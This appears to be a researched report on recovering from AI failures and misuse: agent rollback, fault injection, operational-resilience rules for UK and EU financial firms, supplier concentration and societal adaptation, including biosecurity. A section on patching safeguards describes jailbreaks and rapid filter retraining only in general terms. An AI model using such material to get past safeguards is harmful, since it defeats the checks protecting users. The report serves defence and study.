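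One task shows why it matters which point an agent returns to. The agent had to repair a software library for astronomy and then run a program that made a catalogue of images. Because of a wrong setting, the program overwrote six deliberately broken test files that the agent was supposed to preserve. An agent that carried on could not recreate the originals. An agent that started from scratch got the files back but lost its repairs each time, and failed after 26 restarts. An agent that used rollback returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept its repairs, corrected the setting and finished the task.

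Zhuang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 completed 87.8 per cent of 82 engineering tasks with rollback and 62.2 per cent when it could only carry on. They also tried both methods on identical copies of 50 runs that had already failed. Rollback rescued 30 per cent, and carrying on rescued 8 per cent.

They then removed parts of the system to find out which mattered:

| What the agent had | Tasks completed |
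|---|---|
| Full rollback: files, context and note | 87.8% |
| Files and note restored, but not context | 65.9% |
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Files and context restored, but no note | 51.2% |
| Context and note restored, but not files | 43.9% |

Two of the partial rollbacks did worse than no rollback. When only the context is rolled back, the agent works from a record that no longer matches the files. Without a note about the failed attempt, the agent has no trace of it and may repeat the mistake.

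These results probably overstate how well rollback would work in ordinary use, because after each submission a checking program showed the agent which requirement it had failed. Most offices have no such check, and detecting the failure is often the slowest part of recovery.

A false statement in an agent's memory may survive a restart, because many agents keep notes between sessions. OpenAI found that memory of users sometimes made ChatGPT's flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Operators can save dated versions of an agent's memory, as they do with its files, but they then have to work out when the error entered so that they can remove it without losing more good notes than necessary.

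### Actions that a rollback cannot reverse

Zhuang and colleagues' system restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it cannot take back a message or undo a request to another company's service. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a complete record of that state, the person or agent restoring it must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

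An edit to a private file usually meets all three conditions. A sent payment does not, because getting the money back depends on the recipient or a bank. A published password doesn't either, because deleting the post won't make its readers forget it. The best remaining option is compensation, an action that makes up for the harm without erasing it. The owner can change the password, which makes the published one useless, but no similar step exists for a published medical record.

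Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility. They judged that 62 per cent of the tools change nothing, 6 per cent make changes that can be exactly undone, and 21 per cent belong in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts and may overstate how reversible the tools are. When one of them reviewed 148 tools with the help of an AI system, the new ratings matched the draft for 75 and put 67 in a less reversible class.

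Restoring the saved copy of a file undoes an agent's edit, but it also erases any work a colleague has done on the file since then. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a procedure that merged the two versions kept the later work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes unresolved.

An operator can require a person to approve actions that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi tested rules for when to require approval by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 of the runs, they could identify the action that served an attacker's goal. Their rules would have required approval for all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. The 11 extra cases were all covered because their rules treat retrieving a web page as a possible leak. But both approaches would also have interrupted each ordinary run about 1.6 times on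 average, and people who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them.

Some systems prepare compensating actions in advance. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which writes a compensating action for each step of a job and, if the job fails, carries out those actions in reverse order. This helps only if a suitable action exists and works.

Rollback can also cause an irreversible action to happen twice. If an agent's context goes back to a point before the agent sent a payment, the context no longer shows the payment, and the agent may send it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) discusses ACRFence, a system that guards against this by keeping a log of irreversible actions that rollback does not change. Somebody still has to identify those actions correctly beforehand.

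### Breaking systems on purpose

Engineers can test a recovery plan by causing the failure it is meant to handle, which is called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that this is useful because many faults are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Chaos engineering is fault injection in a live system. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces it to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in the company's own service.

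In a typical trial, engineers decide which measurements should stay normal, then break one part of the system, such as a server, and watch what happens. They usually begin with a small share of the traffic and stop if users suffer more than expected. Testing a live service carries some risk, but a test copy often lacks the real system's traffic and forgotten settings. Engineers can also schedule the trial for when the people who can fix the system are at work.

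A fault injected into an AI agent's run might be a tool that never replies or a message that arrives garbled. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 records of runs by five groups of agents, covering ten types of fault, so that others can test whether their monitors identify and locate each fault.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, used fault injection to study recovery when an agent sends a payment and crashes before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the payment may never have gone through. The usual remedy is idempotency, where repeating a request has no further effect. Each request carries its own identifier, and the receiving system ignores any request whose identifier it has already handled.

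Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, replaying 96 recorded model responses and injecting ten kinds of fault. The actions were simulated alerts, support tickets and case records. In 200 trials where a crash or a repeated request could have duplicated an action, each of three simpler designs duplicated it 117 times, and the full design never did.

Recovery required more than preventing duplicates. When Xu removed the agent's lasting record of what it had started and finished, duplicates still did not occur, but recovery succeeded in only 200 of 300 trials instead of all 300. When he kept the record but removed the step that checks the receiving system to see what happened, all 100 actions that had taken effect just before a crash remained in doubt.

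The full design ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one. It also did not close an action without stored evidence, so faults in storing the evidence left 75 of 100 trials unresolved. A bank might accept these drawbacks for payments but not for questions about opening hours. A design that checked whether each action was authorised blocked all 100 unauthorised actions with no measurable loss of speed, while the design without the check let them all through.

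### Patching safeguards after a new attack

Recovery from misuse includes repairing the safeguard that failed. Adaptive attackers can defeat most published defences, so developers expect to keep finding new jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed putting less effort into a perfect defence and more into noticing each new jailbreak and blocking it quickly.

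They tested five ways of doing this against six kinds of jailbreak. In the most successful, a language model wrote many variations on one observed example, and the researchers retrained a filter on them. Attacks of the same kind then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions less than 1/15 as often. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests. These results assume that the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards, which is the hardest part when an attacker tries to stay unnoticed.

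A later system has worked on real traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter sold by the security company Sangfor, which employs several of the paper's authors. When staff confirm a new threat, AI agents generate training examples, check them and retrain the filter. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

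Each update starts from a confirmed threat and at least 30 examples of it, so a faster update reduces total exposure by a smaller proportion when detection is slow. If nobody notices an attack for ten days, cutting the update from 65 hours to 20 shortens exposure from 305 hours to 260, or by about 15 per cent.

How much harm an attacker can do before the developer patches a jailbreak depends on the kind of misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches every 24 hours. A real attacker who found a jailbreak might make only a few useful requests in that time, because the rest of the plan requires offline work. Rapid patching would then interrupt the plan early. But the patch would come too late if the attacker needed only one answer.

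Patches also have side effects. Anthropic says that the safeguard it added to Fable 5 in June 2026 blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the safeguard also flags more harmless programming requests. The company argues that developers should respond to jailbreaks according to their severity. It proposes judging severity by how much more a technique lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it.

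Developers can patch a model this way only while they control it. A company running its own copy of an open-weight model can install a corrected version, but the developer can't require it to, and an attacker will keep using the old version.

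## Keeping services running when the AI they depend on fails

A developer that controls its model can repair it, but can also change or withdraw it at a bad time for customers. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, companies that relied on it had to switch to another model, give the work back to people or stop the service. More thorough accuracy tests would not have prepared them for losing access to the model.

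*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that most rules for AI concern the quality of the model. The European Union's AI Act and several voluntary standards address whether a system is safe, fair, accurate and well documented. A bank can satisfy all of them and still be unable to operate without the model. Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, adds that firms usually have one team check the models and another keep services running, and that the two rarely share a list of the AI systems in use.

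He gives no figures for this, but a survey the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October 2026 partly supports him. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 94 per cent of respondents had firm-wide AI policies or standards. Firms rated many of their cloud suppliers, which rent out computing power over the internet, as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

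### The UK and EU rules on operational resilience

The FCA supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Both require firms to plan on the assumption that systems will fail. These rules concern whether customers can still use a firm's services, unlike bank capital tests, which assess whether a bank can absorb losses.

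The PRA's *Operational resilience* (2022) sets out steps for keeping services running. A firm first identifies its important business services, such as letting customers report a stolen card. For each one it sets an impact tolerance, the maximum disruption to the service that it judges tolerable. It then maps the people, technology and suppliers the service depends on. Finally, it tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, and fixes the weaknesses it finds.

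A bank might set a tolerance of four hours for disruption to its service for reporting stolen cards. If an AI assistant takes most of the reports, the bank's map of the service has to include the assistant, the developer of its model, the cloud supplier that runs it and the telephone staff. In one scenario, the developer withdraws the model for a week. The bank passes if staff can take over all the reports within three hours, even though the assistant stays offline all week, but fails if they need two days. Because the tolerance applies to the whole service, a bank that fails can look for a second model, train more staff or simplify the process.

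Firms choose their own scenarios, so they can leave out the threat that matters, as the designers of the bank capital tests did. This risk is smaller when a scenario starts with the loss of a supplier, whatever the cause, as is also true of recovery drills.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Firms must manage their IT risks, classify and report incidents, test their resilience, and control risks from suppliers. DORA also lets European authorities directly oversee the most critical technology suppliers.

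Both sets of rules already cover AI, according to Shelby. Under DORA, an AI system that supports a financial service counts as information technology. Under the UK rules, it is one of the resources that a firm must map and test. In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI, without proposing new rules. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, keep fallbacks for delivering a service without the AI, and know how much they rely on a single model.

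### Faults that a time limit misses

An impact tolerance measured only in hours offline assumes that a service is either up or down, so it misses silent degradation.

Shelby's example is a model that decides who gets credit. The lender gradually takes on customers who differ from those the model was trained on. The model still scores every application within its time limit, but its estimates become less and less accurate for the new customers. Because the service stays online throughout, it does not breach a tolerance of four hours offline.

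In a hypothetical case, the lender receives 1,000 applications a day, and the model at first decides 4 per cent of them wrongly. The error rate then rises by a tenth of a percentage point each day. After 60 days it has reached 10 per cent, and the lender has made 1,830 more wrong decisions than it would have at the original rate, even though availability has been 100 per cent throughout. If the lender had decided in advance to treat the model as failed at an error rate of 6 per cent, and could measure that rate accurately, it would have stopped using the model after 20 days and 210 extra wrong decisions.

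Measuring the error rate is the hard part, because a lender only learns that a loan was a mistake when the borrower stops paying, perhaps a year later. It may never learn that it should have approved an application it refused. Monitors therefore have to rely on earlier signs. Shelby recommends tracking the mix of applications coming in, testing the model on cases where the lender knows the right answer, and checking the model's calibration. A model is calibrated if its estimates match what happens, so that when it gives each of 100 borrowers a 5 per cent chance of defaulting, about 5 of them default.

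The two checks catch different faults. Results on the known cases will fall if the supplier replaces the model with a worse one, but they will stay the same if the customers change and the model does not. Only the mix of new applications will give early warning of that change. A lender that used only one check could miss half of Shelby's examples of silent degradation.

Small samples also make it hard to enforce a tolerance for correctness. If expert staff review 200 decisions a week and raise an alarm at 12 or more errors, they will raise a false alarm in about one week in ten while the true error rate is still 4 per cent. If the error rate rises to 6 per cent, they will notice in only just over half of weeks. Reviewing 2,000 decisions a week, with an alarm at 100 or more errors, would produce a false alarm in fewer than one week in 50 and catch the higher rate about 97 per cent of the time,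 but it would take ten times the labour.

Few banks seem to monitor continuously. In a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, reported in IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 19 per cent said their bank monitored model drift in real time and 42 per cent said it had no defined "kill switches" for models that cross preset limits. The software company SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks, took part in the research and have an interest in finding a gap. But Lewis Silkin reports that the British survey also found monitoring and periodic review after a system goes live to be much less common than checks beforehand.

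Monitoring is harder still when the model belongs to a supplier. Shelby concedes that a firm may be unable to see inside a supplier's model, and that the supplier may change the version without notice. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of respondents to the British survey relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts for their most important external systems. A contract can require the supplier to announce a new version, but the supplier can't tell whether a lender's customers have changed.

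### Shelby's framework

Shelby proposes extending the existing rules to AI in five steps. A firm maps the AI systems each important service depends on, ranks them, sets tolerances for correctness as well as time offline, tests its fallbacks, and adds up how much it depends on each supplier.

The ranking uses a grid of criticality, or how badly the loss of the AI system would damage an important service, and substitutability, or how easily the firm could carry on without the system. Shelby divides substitutability into three classes. Another model or supplier could replace a substitutable system with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. If a degradable system fails, the firm can fall back on a reduced service or one without AI, such as a manual process, and stay within its impact tolerance. An irreducible system has no workable fallback, so the firm loses the service if the system fails.

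| Tier | Criticality | Without the AI system | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No workable fallback | Tell the board, plan an exit, and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | High | Another model, a manual process or simple rules could take over | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse |
| 3 | Low | No workable fallback | Contain it, and watch for its spread into important services |
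| 4 | Low | Another model could take over | Ordinary monitoring |

Shelby's main claim is that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced" is not a control. Firms often say that people will take over if the AI fails. For that to be true, the firm has to employ those people, and they have to know how to do the work without the AI and practise often enough to keep the skill. If the firm has closed down the manual process, the AI system belongs in Tier 1, regardless of what the firm has documented.

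His first example is an assistant that answers customers' questions. The assistant is important, but it belongs in Tier 2 because the firm still has a contact centre that could take over. How many staff the firm needs depends on what it has promised to keep going. Say the assistant answers 8,000 of 10,000 questions a day and 40 staff answer the rest, 50 each. If the assistant fails, the staff can answer only a fifth of the questions. But if 1,500 are urgent, they can answer all of those and 500 others. This is graceful degradation, which means losing some function in a planned order instead of losing it all at once. It works only if something other than the assistant can pick out the urgent questions.

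The assistant then improves until it answers 9,000 questions a day. The firm sees that 20 staff can handle the remaining 1,000, and lets the other 20 go. Nothing changes for customers until the assistant fails, when at least 500 urgent questions a day will go unanswered. Shelby considers this temptation to cut the contact centre a bigger risk than the assistant's failure. Because of this temptation, a more reliable assistant can also leave the firm less able to cope without it.

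In the second example, a bank replaces the fixed rules it used to spot suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. If it has switched off the old rules and has no other method, the model is in Tier 1. If the model drifts, it may let suspicious payments through or block honest ones without an outage. Shelby suggests that the bank consider keeping an up-to-date set of rules as a fallback.

The bank would also need enough staff to check the payments the rules flag. If the model flags 1,000 payments a day for staff to check and the cruder rules flag 5,000, switching to the rules leaves 4,000 payments a day that nobody has time to examine. The bank would have to hold them all up, let them all through, or decide beforehand which kinds to prioritise. Running the rules on a sample of payments every day would keep them in working order and provide a check on the model. A sudden rise in disagreements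 between the two would give staff a reason to investigate, although it would not show which was wrong.

Shelby's framework is a proposal illustrated with invented examples, and there appears to be no published test of whether firms that use the grid recover faster than firms that don't. He acknowledges that its categories are coarse. Tier 2 includes both systems backed up by a second AI supplier and systems backed up by a manual process, but a failure that hits many AI suppliers at once would disable only the first kind of backup. The framework's most useful feature may be that one department's decision can move a system into a higher tier. A manager who cuts the contact centre or switches off the old rules would then have to explain the change to whoever is responsible for keeping the service running.

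### Whether people can take the work back

A human fallback can weaken through staff turnover alone. If a fifth of the staff who know a manual process leave each year and the firm trains nobody to replace them, about a third will remain after five years. Those who remain may also get worse at the work, which is harder to measure.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They examined colonoscopies, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland. At the end of 2021, the centres had introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths. Afterwards they used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

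The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

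If exposure to AI caused the drop, it led doctors to miss adenomas in about 60 of every 1,000 patients they examined without AI. But the study was observational, so something else that changed between the two periods may have caused the drop. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried in the second. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

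The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. An increased workload or healthier patients would explain lower rates both with and without AI. But the result also fits a loss of skill that the tool only partly made up for.

Even if the effect is causal, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to the tool's prompts, rather than lost skill. Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a growth. The distinction matters for a fallback because people can perhaps recover their attention within days of losing the AI, while lost skill needs retraining. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then test them all on the same recorded examinations.

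The study is also relevant to the usual remedy of letting people keep doing part of the work themselves. After the tool arrived, the doctors still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without it, far more practice than most firms would pay for. If AI caused the decline, regular practice was not enough to prevent it, and a firm would also need to check how well its staff perform without the AI. If AI did not cause it, the study provides little evidence about people who have stopped doing a task, which is the usual position of staff behind a fully automated service.

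A lender could give a random 5 per cent of its applications to staff who cannot see the model's answer. That would keep some staff in practice and provide an independent check for drift in the model. It would not show whether staff could handle all the applications at once, so the lender would still need an occasional full-scale drill.

### Many firms and few suppliers

Concentration is the dependence of many organisations on the same few suppliers. It can grow even when every firm chooses its own supplier sensibly. For example, ten banks might be choosing between one supplier whose service fails on 1 per cent of days and others that each fail on 2 per cent of days, independently of the rest. If each bank looks only at its own risk, all ten will choose the first supplier.

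| | All ten banks use the best supplier | Each bank uses a different supplier, failing on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank is down on a given day | 1% | 2% |
| Average number of banks down | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that three or more are down on the same day | 1% | about 0.09% |
| How often that happens | 3 or 4 days a year | about once in three years |

Spreading the ten banks across different suppliers doubles the number of outages, but customers of a bank that is down can nearly always use another one. If all ten banks share a supplier, they go down together. No bank has a reason to accept a worse supplier for the sake of the other nine, and none can tell from its own records how many others have chosen the same supplier.

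Two suppliers, like layers of defence, add less protection than they seem to if both depend on the same service. If two models each fail independently on one day in a hundred, both will fail on the same day about once in ten thousand days. If both also run on a cloud service that fails on one day in a thousand, a day without either becomes about eleven times as likely. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 caused simultaneous outages at otherwise unrelated companies that used the same security software.

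A backup supplier may also lack the capacity to take on a failed supplier's customers. If half of all firms use one model developer and a quarter use another, a failure at the first could triple demand on the second. Each firm may have tested the switch successfully, but without the others switching at the same time. Shared models can spread errors as well as outages. If a widely used credit model wrongly rejects an applicant at one bank, other banks that use it will reject the applicant too.

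Shelby's third example is of concentration inside a single firm, which uses one supplier's model for its customer assistant, several office tools and a system that reads new customers' documents. Each use may look minor, but if the model failed, the firm would lose them all at once. He recommends a layer of software between the firm's programs and the model, so that engineers can change suppliers in one place. They would still have to test the second model beforehand, since it may respond differently to the same instructions.

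British financial firms have come to depend more on outside suppliers for AI. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that suppliers provided 17 per cent of the AI systems in the regulators' survey in 2022, 33 per cent in 2024 and 39 per cent in 2026. Among the most important systems, the share rose from 35 to 53 per cent between 2024 and 2026. Over the same period, the three largest model suppliers' share of reported relationships rose from 44 to 54 per cent, and the three largest cloud suppliers' share from 73 to 79 per cent, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA* for 2024 and Lewis Silkin for 2026. Part of these increases may be an artefact, because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, as Legal 500 notes.

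The trade body techUK argues that British finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as it has control and choice. That is reasonable, since a bad update could still disable a model that a bank built itself. But a choice of suppliers helps in an emergency only if the firm has already tested the alternative.

### What the authorities have done about concentration

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, published an assessment of AI in April 2025. According to Shelby, the committee identified reliance on a few suppliers of models and computing infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk, the risk that many firms get into trouble together.

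In May 2026 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement about a different danger, attackers who use AI. By Shelby's account, it warned that the most advanced models could already do more in cyberattacks than a skilled human, faster and at lower cost. The three authorities told firms to improve how they fix software weaknesses, oversee suppliers and recover, but introduced no new rules. Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) reports that a later FCA review of firms found AI was speeding up the discovery of weaknesses beyond firms' ability to respond. The two dangers are connected because an attacker who breaks into a shared supplier can disrupt all of its customers.

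The Treasury has also begun to use a power Parliament gave it in 2023 to designate suppliers as critical third parties, which are companies whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. A cloud outage affected numerous financial firms in October 2025, and in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see".

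The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover the companies through which Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle serve the UK (UK Government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (The Paypers, *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*), bringing the total to nine. Under DORA, the European authorities have designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM and Microsoft (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*).

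Cloud suppliers now come under direct oversight in the UK, but no company whose main business is developing AI models does. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that the Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations and said the government might have to designate specific AI firms as their use grows. Overseeing cloud suppliers covers part of the risk, since many AI models run on their services, but it doesn't cover an independent developer's decision to change or withdraw a model.

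Designation lets regulators collect information from a supplier, assess its resilience and enforce rules on it, but only for the services that matter to the whole financial sector. This can make the supplier less likely to fail and quicker to warn its customers, but it can't create a second supplier. A British designation also would not have overridden the American order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

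Firms and regulators have started to rehearse for failures that would affect many firms at once. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes an exercise called SIMEX 26, completed on 8 October 2026, in which British financial firms and the authorities responded to an imagined worldwide disruption of cloud services. A joint exercise can reveal problems that no firm would find alone, such as ten banks planning to move to the same backup supplier. The Bank of England now expects firms to act on the results.

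## How a society absorbs the misuse of AI

Exercises such as SIMEX 26 prepare firms for losing an AI service. But when an AI system is misused, it keeps working and helps someone do harm, often to people who have never used it. Those people cannot protect themselves by switching supplier, and they depend on hospitals, public agencies and other organisations that may have no dealings with the system's developer.

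### From capability to impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces the path from an AI system to the damage it contributes to. A developer creates a capability, which spreads to other users. Someone then uses it in a way that could cause harm. If the attempt succeeds, it causes an initial harm, which leads to a wider impact.

In the main example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write fraudulent messages tailored to individual employees of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact may come much later, if a foreign state buys the stolen designs and copies a weapon.

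Developers and governments can act on the first two steps by training a model to refuse some requests or by limiting who can use it. Bernardi and colleagues call the measures that act later "adaptation". These measures take as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread, and try to reduce the harm that follows:

- Avoidance makes harmful use less likely by making it harder or more costly. The manufacturer can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can threaten to prosecute.
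- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The manufacturer can train its staff to spot fraudulent messages and let only a few people open sensitive files.
- Remedy reduces the impact once the initial harm has occurred. If the manufacturer had put false documents among its files, the buyer could not rely on the stolen designs.

The classification depends on when a measure takes effect. The false documents count as remedy, even though the manufacturer plants them before the theft, because they have no effect until afterwards. Prison sentences follow crimes, but they count as avoidance to the extent that the prospect of prison deters people.

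Each kind of measure reduces one factor in a simple estimate:

expected loss = attempts × share that succeed × loss from each success

If there are ten attempts at misuse a year, one in five succeeds, and each success causes 50 units of damage, the expected loss is 100 units a year. Halving any one of these three factors cuts the loss to 50, and halving all three cuts it to 12.5. In practice the factors affect one another, since better defences at one company may send criminals to another.

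Bernardi and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, doubt that restrictions can hold as it becomes cheaper to match a given AI system. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. A government that tried to oversee everyone able to train such a model would have to watch smaller and smaller organisations. They add that removing a model's knowledge of virology, which might hinder a terrorist, would also hinder students and people trying to fight disease.

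The framework helps people think of measures but doesn't show which ones work, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about the merits of those they list. They define resilience as society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking the results. Checking the results is therefore essential, but it is the step with the least evidence.

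### An AI-assisted biological attack

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to election manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but it also fits a biological attack. If an AI model gives a malicious group the help it needs to produce a dangerous pathogen, the initial harm is the first infections, and the impact is the illness, death and disruption that follow.

The earliest measure is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order for laboratories check the ordered sequence and the customer before they deliver. Screening is a form of avoidance, and therefore of prevention. It works well only if nearly all suppliers do it, because an attacker needs just one that does not. This is an argument for requiring screening by law, since a careful supplier acting alone loses some business while attackers can still order elsewhere.

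Early detection allows the response to an outbreak to begin sooner, though it cannot prevent the first infections. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found ten days earlier is a quarter of the size when the response begins. This helps only if somebody acts on the warning, for example by tracing contacts and isolating people who are ill.

Protective equipment and clean indoor air can prevent some of the first infections and slow later spread. Suppose each infected person infects two others on average. Starting from a single case, the tenth round of infection produces 1,024 new cases. If masks and air filters cut transmission by 30 per cent, each person infects 1.4 others and the tenth round produces about 29. If they cut it by more than half, the outbreak shrinks. These measures don't require anyone to identify the pathogen in advance, though clean air helps only against airborne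 diseases.

Medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and antibiotics, usually have to match the pathogen more closely. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is using an OpenAI model in its "100 Days Mission" to develop vaccines faster. One target is the strain behind an Ebola outbreak that the World Health Organization declared an emergency in May 2026. That strain has no licensed vaccine, even though it occurs naturally and doctors already know it.

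Even a vaccine that arrived 100 days after the first case could be late. If cases doubled every five days, they would grow about a million-fold before it was ready. If other measures slowed the doubling time to 20 days, they would grow 32-fold. (Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour.) Measures that slow the spread, such as masks and clean air, are therefore more useful when a vaccine is on the way, and they make the vaccine more useful too.

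Finally, hospitals, water companies and food suppliers have to keep working when many of their staff are ill or staying at home. Bengio and colleagues describe how one service held up another after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012. The airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work. A hospital with a good emergency plan could have the same problem if schools closed and its nurses had no childcare.

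| Measure | When it takes effect | What it mainly does |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders and customers | Before an attack | Prevents it |
| Protective equipment and clean air | Before and after the first infections | Prevents infections and slows the spread |
| Early detection | After the first infections | Lets the response start sooner |
| Vaccines and treatments | Mostly after the first infections | Limit illness and death, and help recovery |
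| Continuity of essential services | Throughout the outbreak | Limits further harm and helps recovery |

The line between prevention and recovery is less clear for a society than for a computer system. A vaccine given during an outbreak helps society recover by preventing infection in the people who receive it. Because deaths are irreversible, most of the benefit of "remedy" comes from preventing further infections.

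AI may help attackers and defenders by different amounts. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. They also warn that research meant for defence can help attackers. A government therefore can't assume that giving everyone better biological AI will make the public safer.

### The adaptation buffer

Defences need to be in place before many people can use a dangerous capability. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called the time available the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It runs from when a capability appears in the most advanced models to when models with that capability have spread widely. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

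Toner distinguishes between two targets for policy. One is the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, which cost more and more to train. The other is a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, which becomes cheaper to reproduce once a model achieves it. Biological misuse depends on the fixed capability. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

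Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Researchers can forecast a dangerous capability earlier, so that preparation can begin before any model has it, and developers can delay the release of open-weight models that have it. She therefore supports some limited restrictions, but opposes trying to keep a capability out of circulation indefinitely.

The buffer looks short compared with the time defences take. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the models the public can obtain trail the best by a few months at most. Toner describes a lag of months or years before an openly available equivalent appears. She adds that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. None of these estimates is specific to biology. By contrast, Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people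 widely understood the harm.

In biosecurity, even the early steps can be slow. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, and cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. In October 2026 the UK government put £100 million into a new AI biosecurity laboratory (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI and Anthropic added up to £200 million in credits and access to models, but no cash. If a lag of a few months applied to this capability, the buffer would have ended before the laboratory got its money.

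A hypothetical case shows which defences a longer buffer can help. Say the buffer lasts nine months, a screening law takes six months to introduce, a stockpile of protective equipment takes 18 months to build, and fitting air filters in public buildings takes ten years. Only the law is ready in time. The stockpile is nine months late and the filters are more than nine years late. Forecasting the capability six months earlier and delaying open release by a year would extend the buffer to 27 months. The stockpile would then be ready, but the filters would still be nearly eight years late. (Half a stockpile would be better than none.)

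Governments can't wait for a warning about a particular AI model before starting on the slowest defences, so they need other reasons to build them. Protection against natural disease is one such reason, since clean air and better outbreak monitoring would be useful even if nobody ever used AI to make a pathogen.

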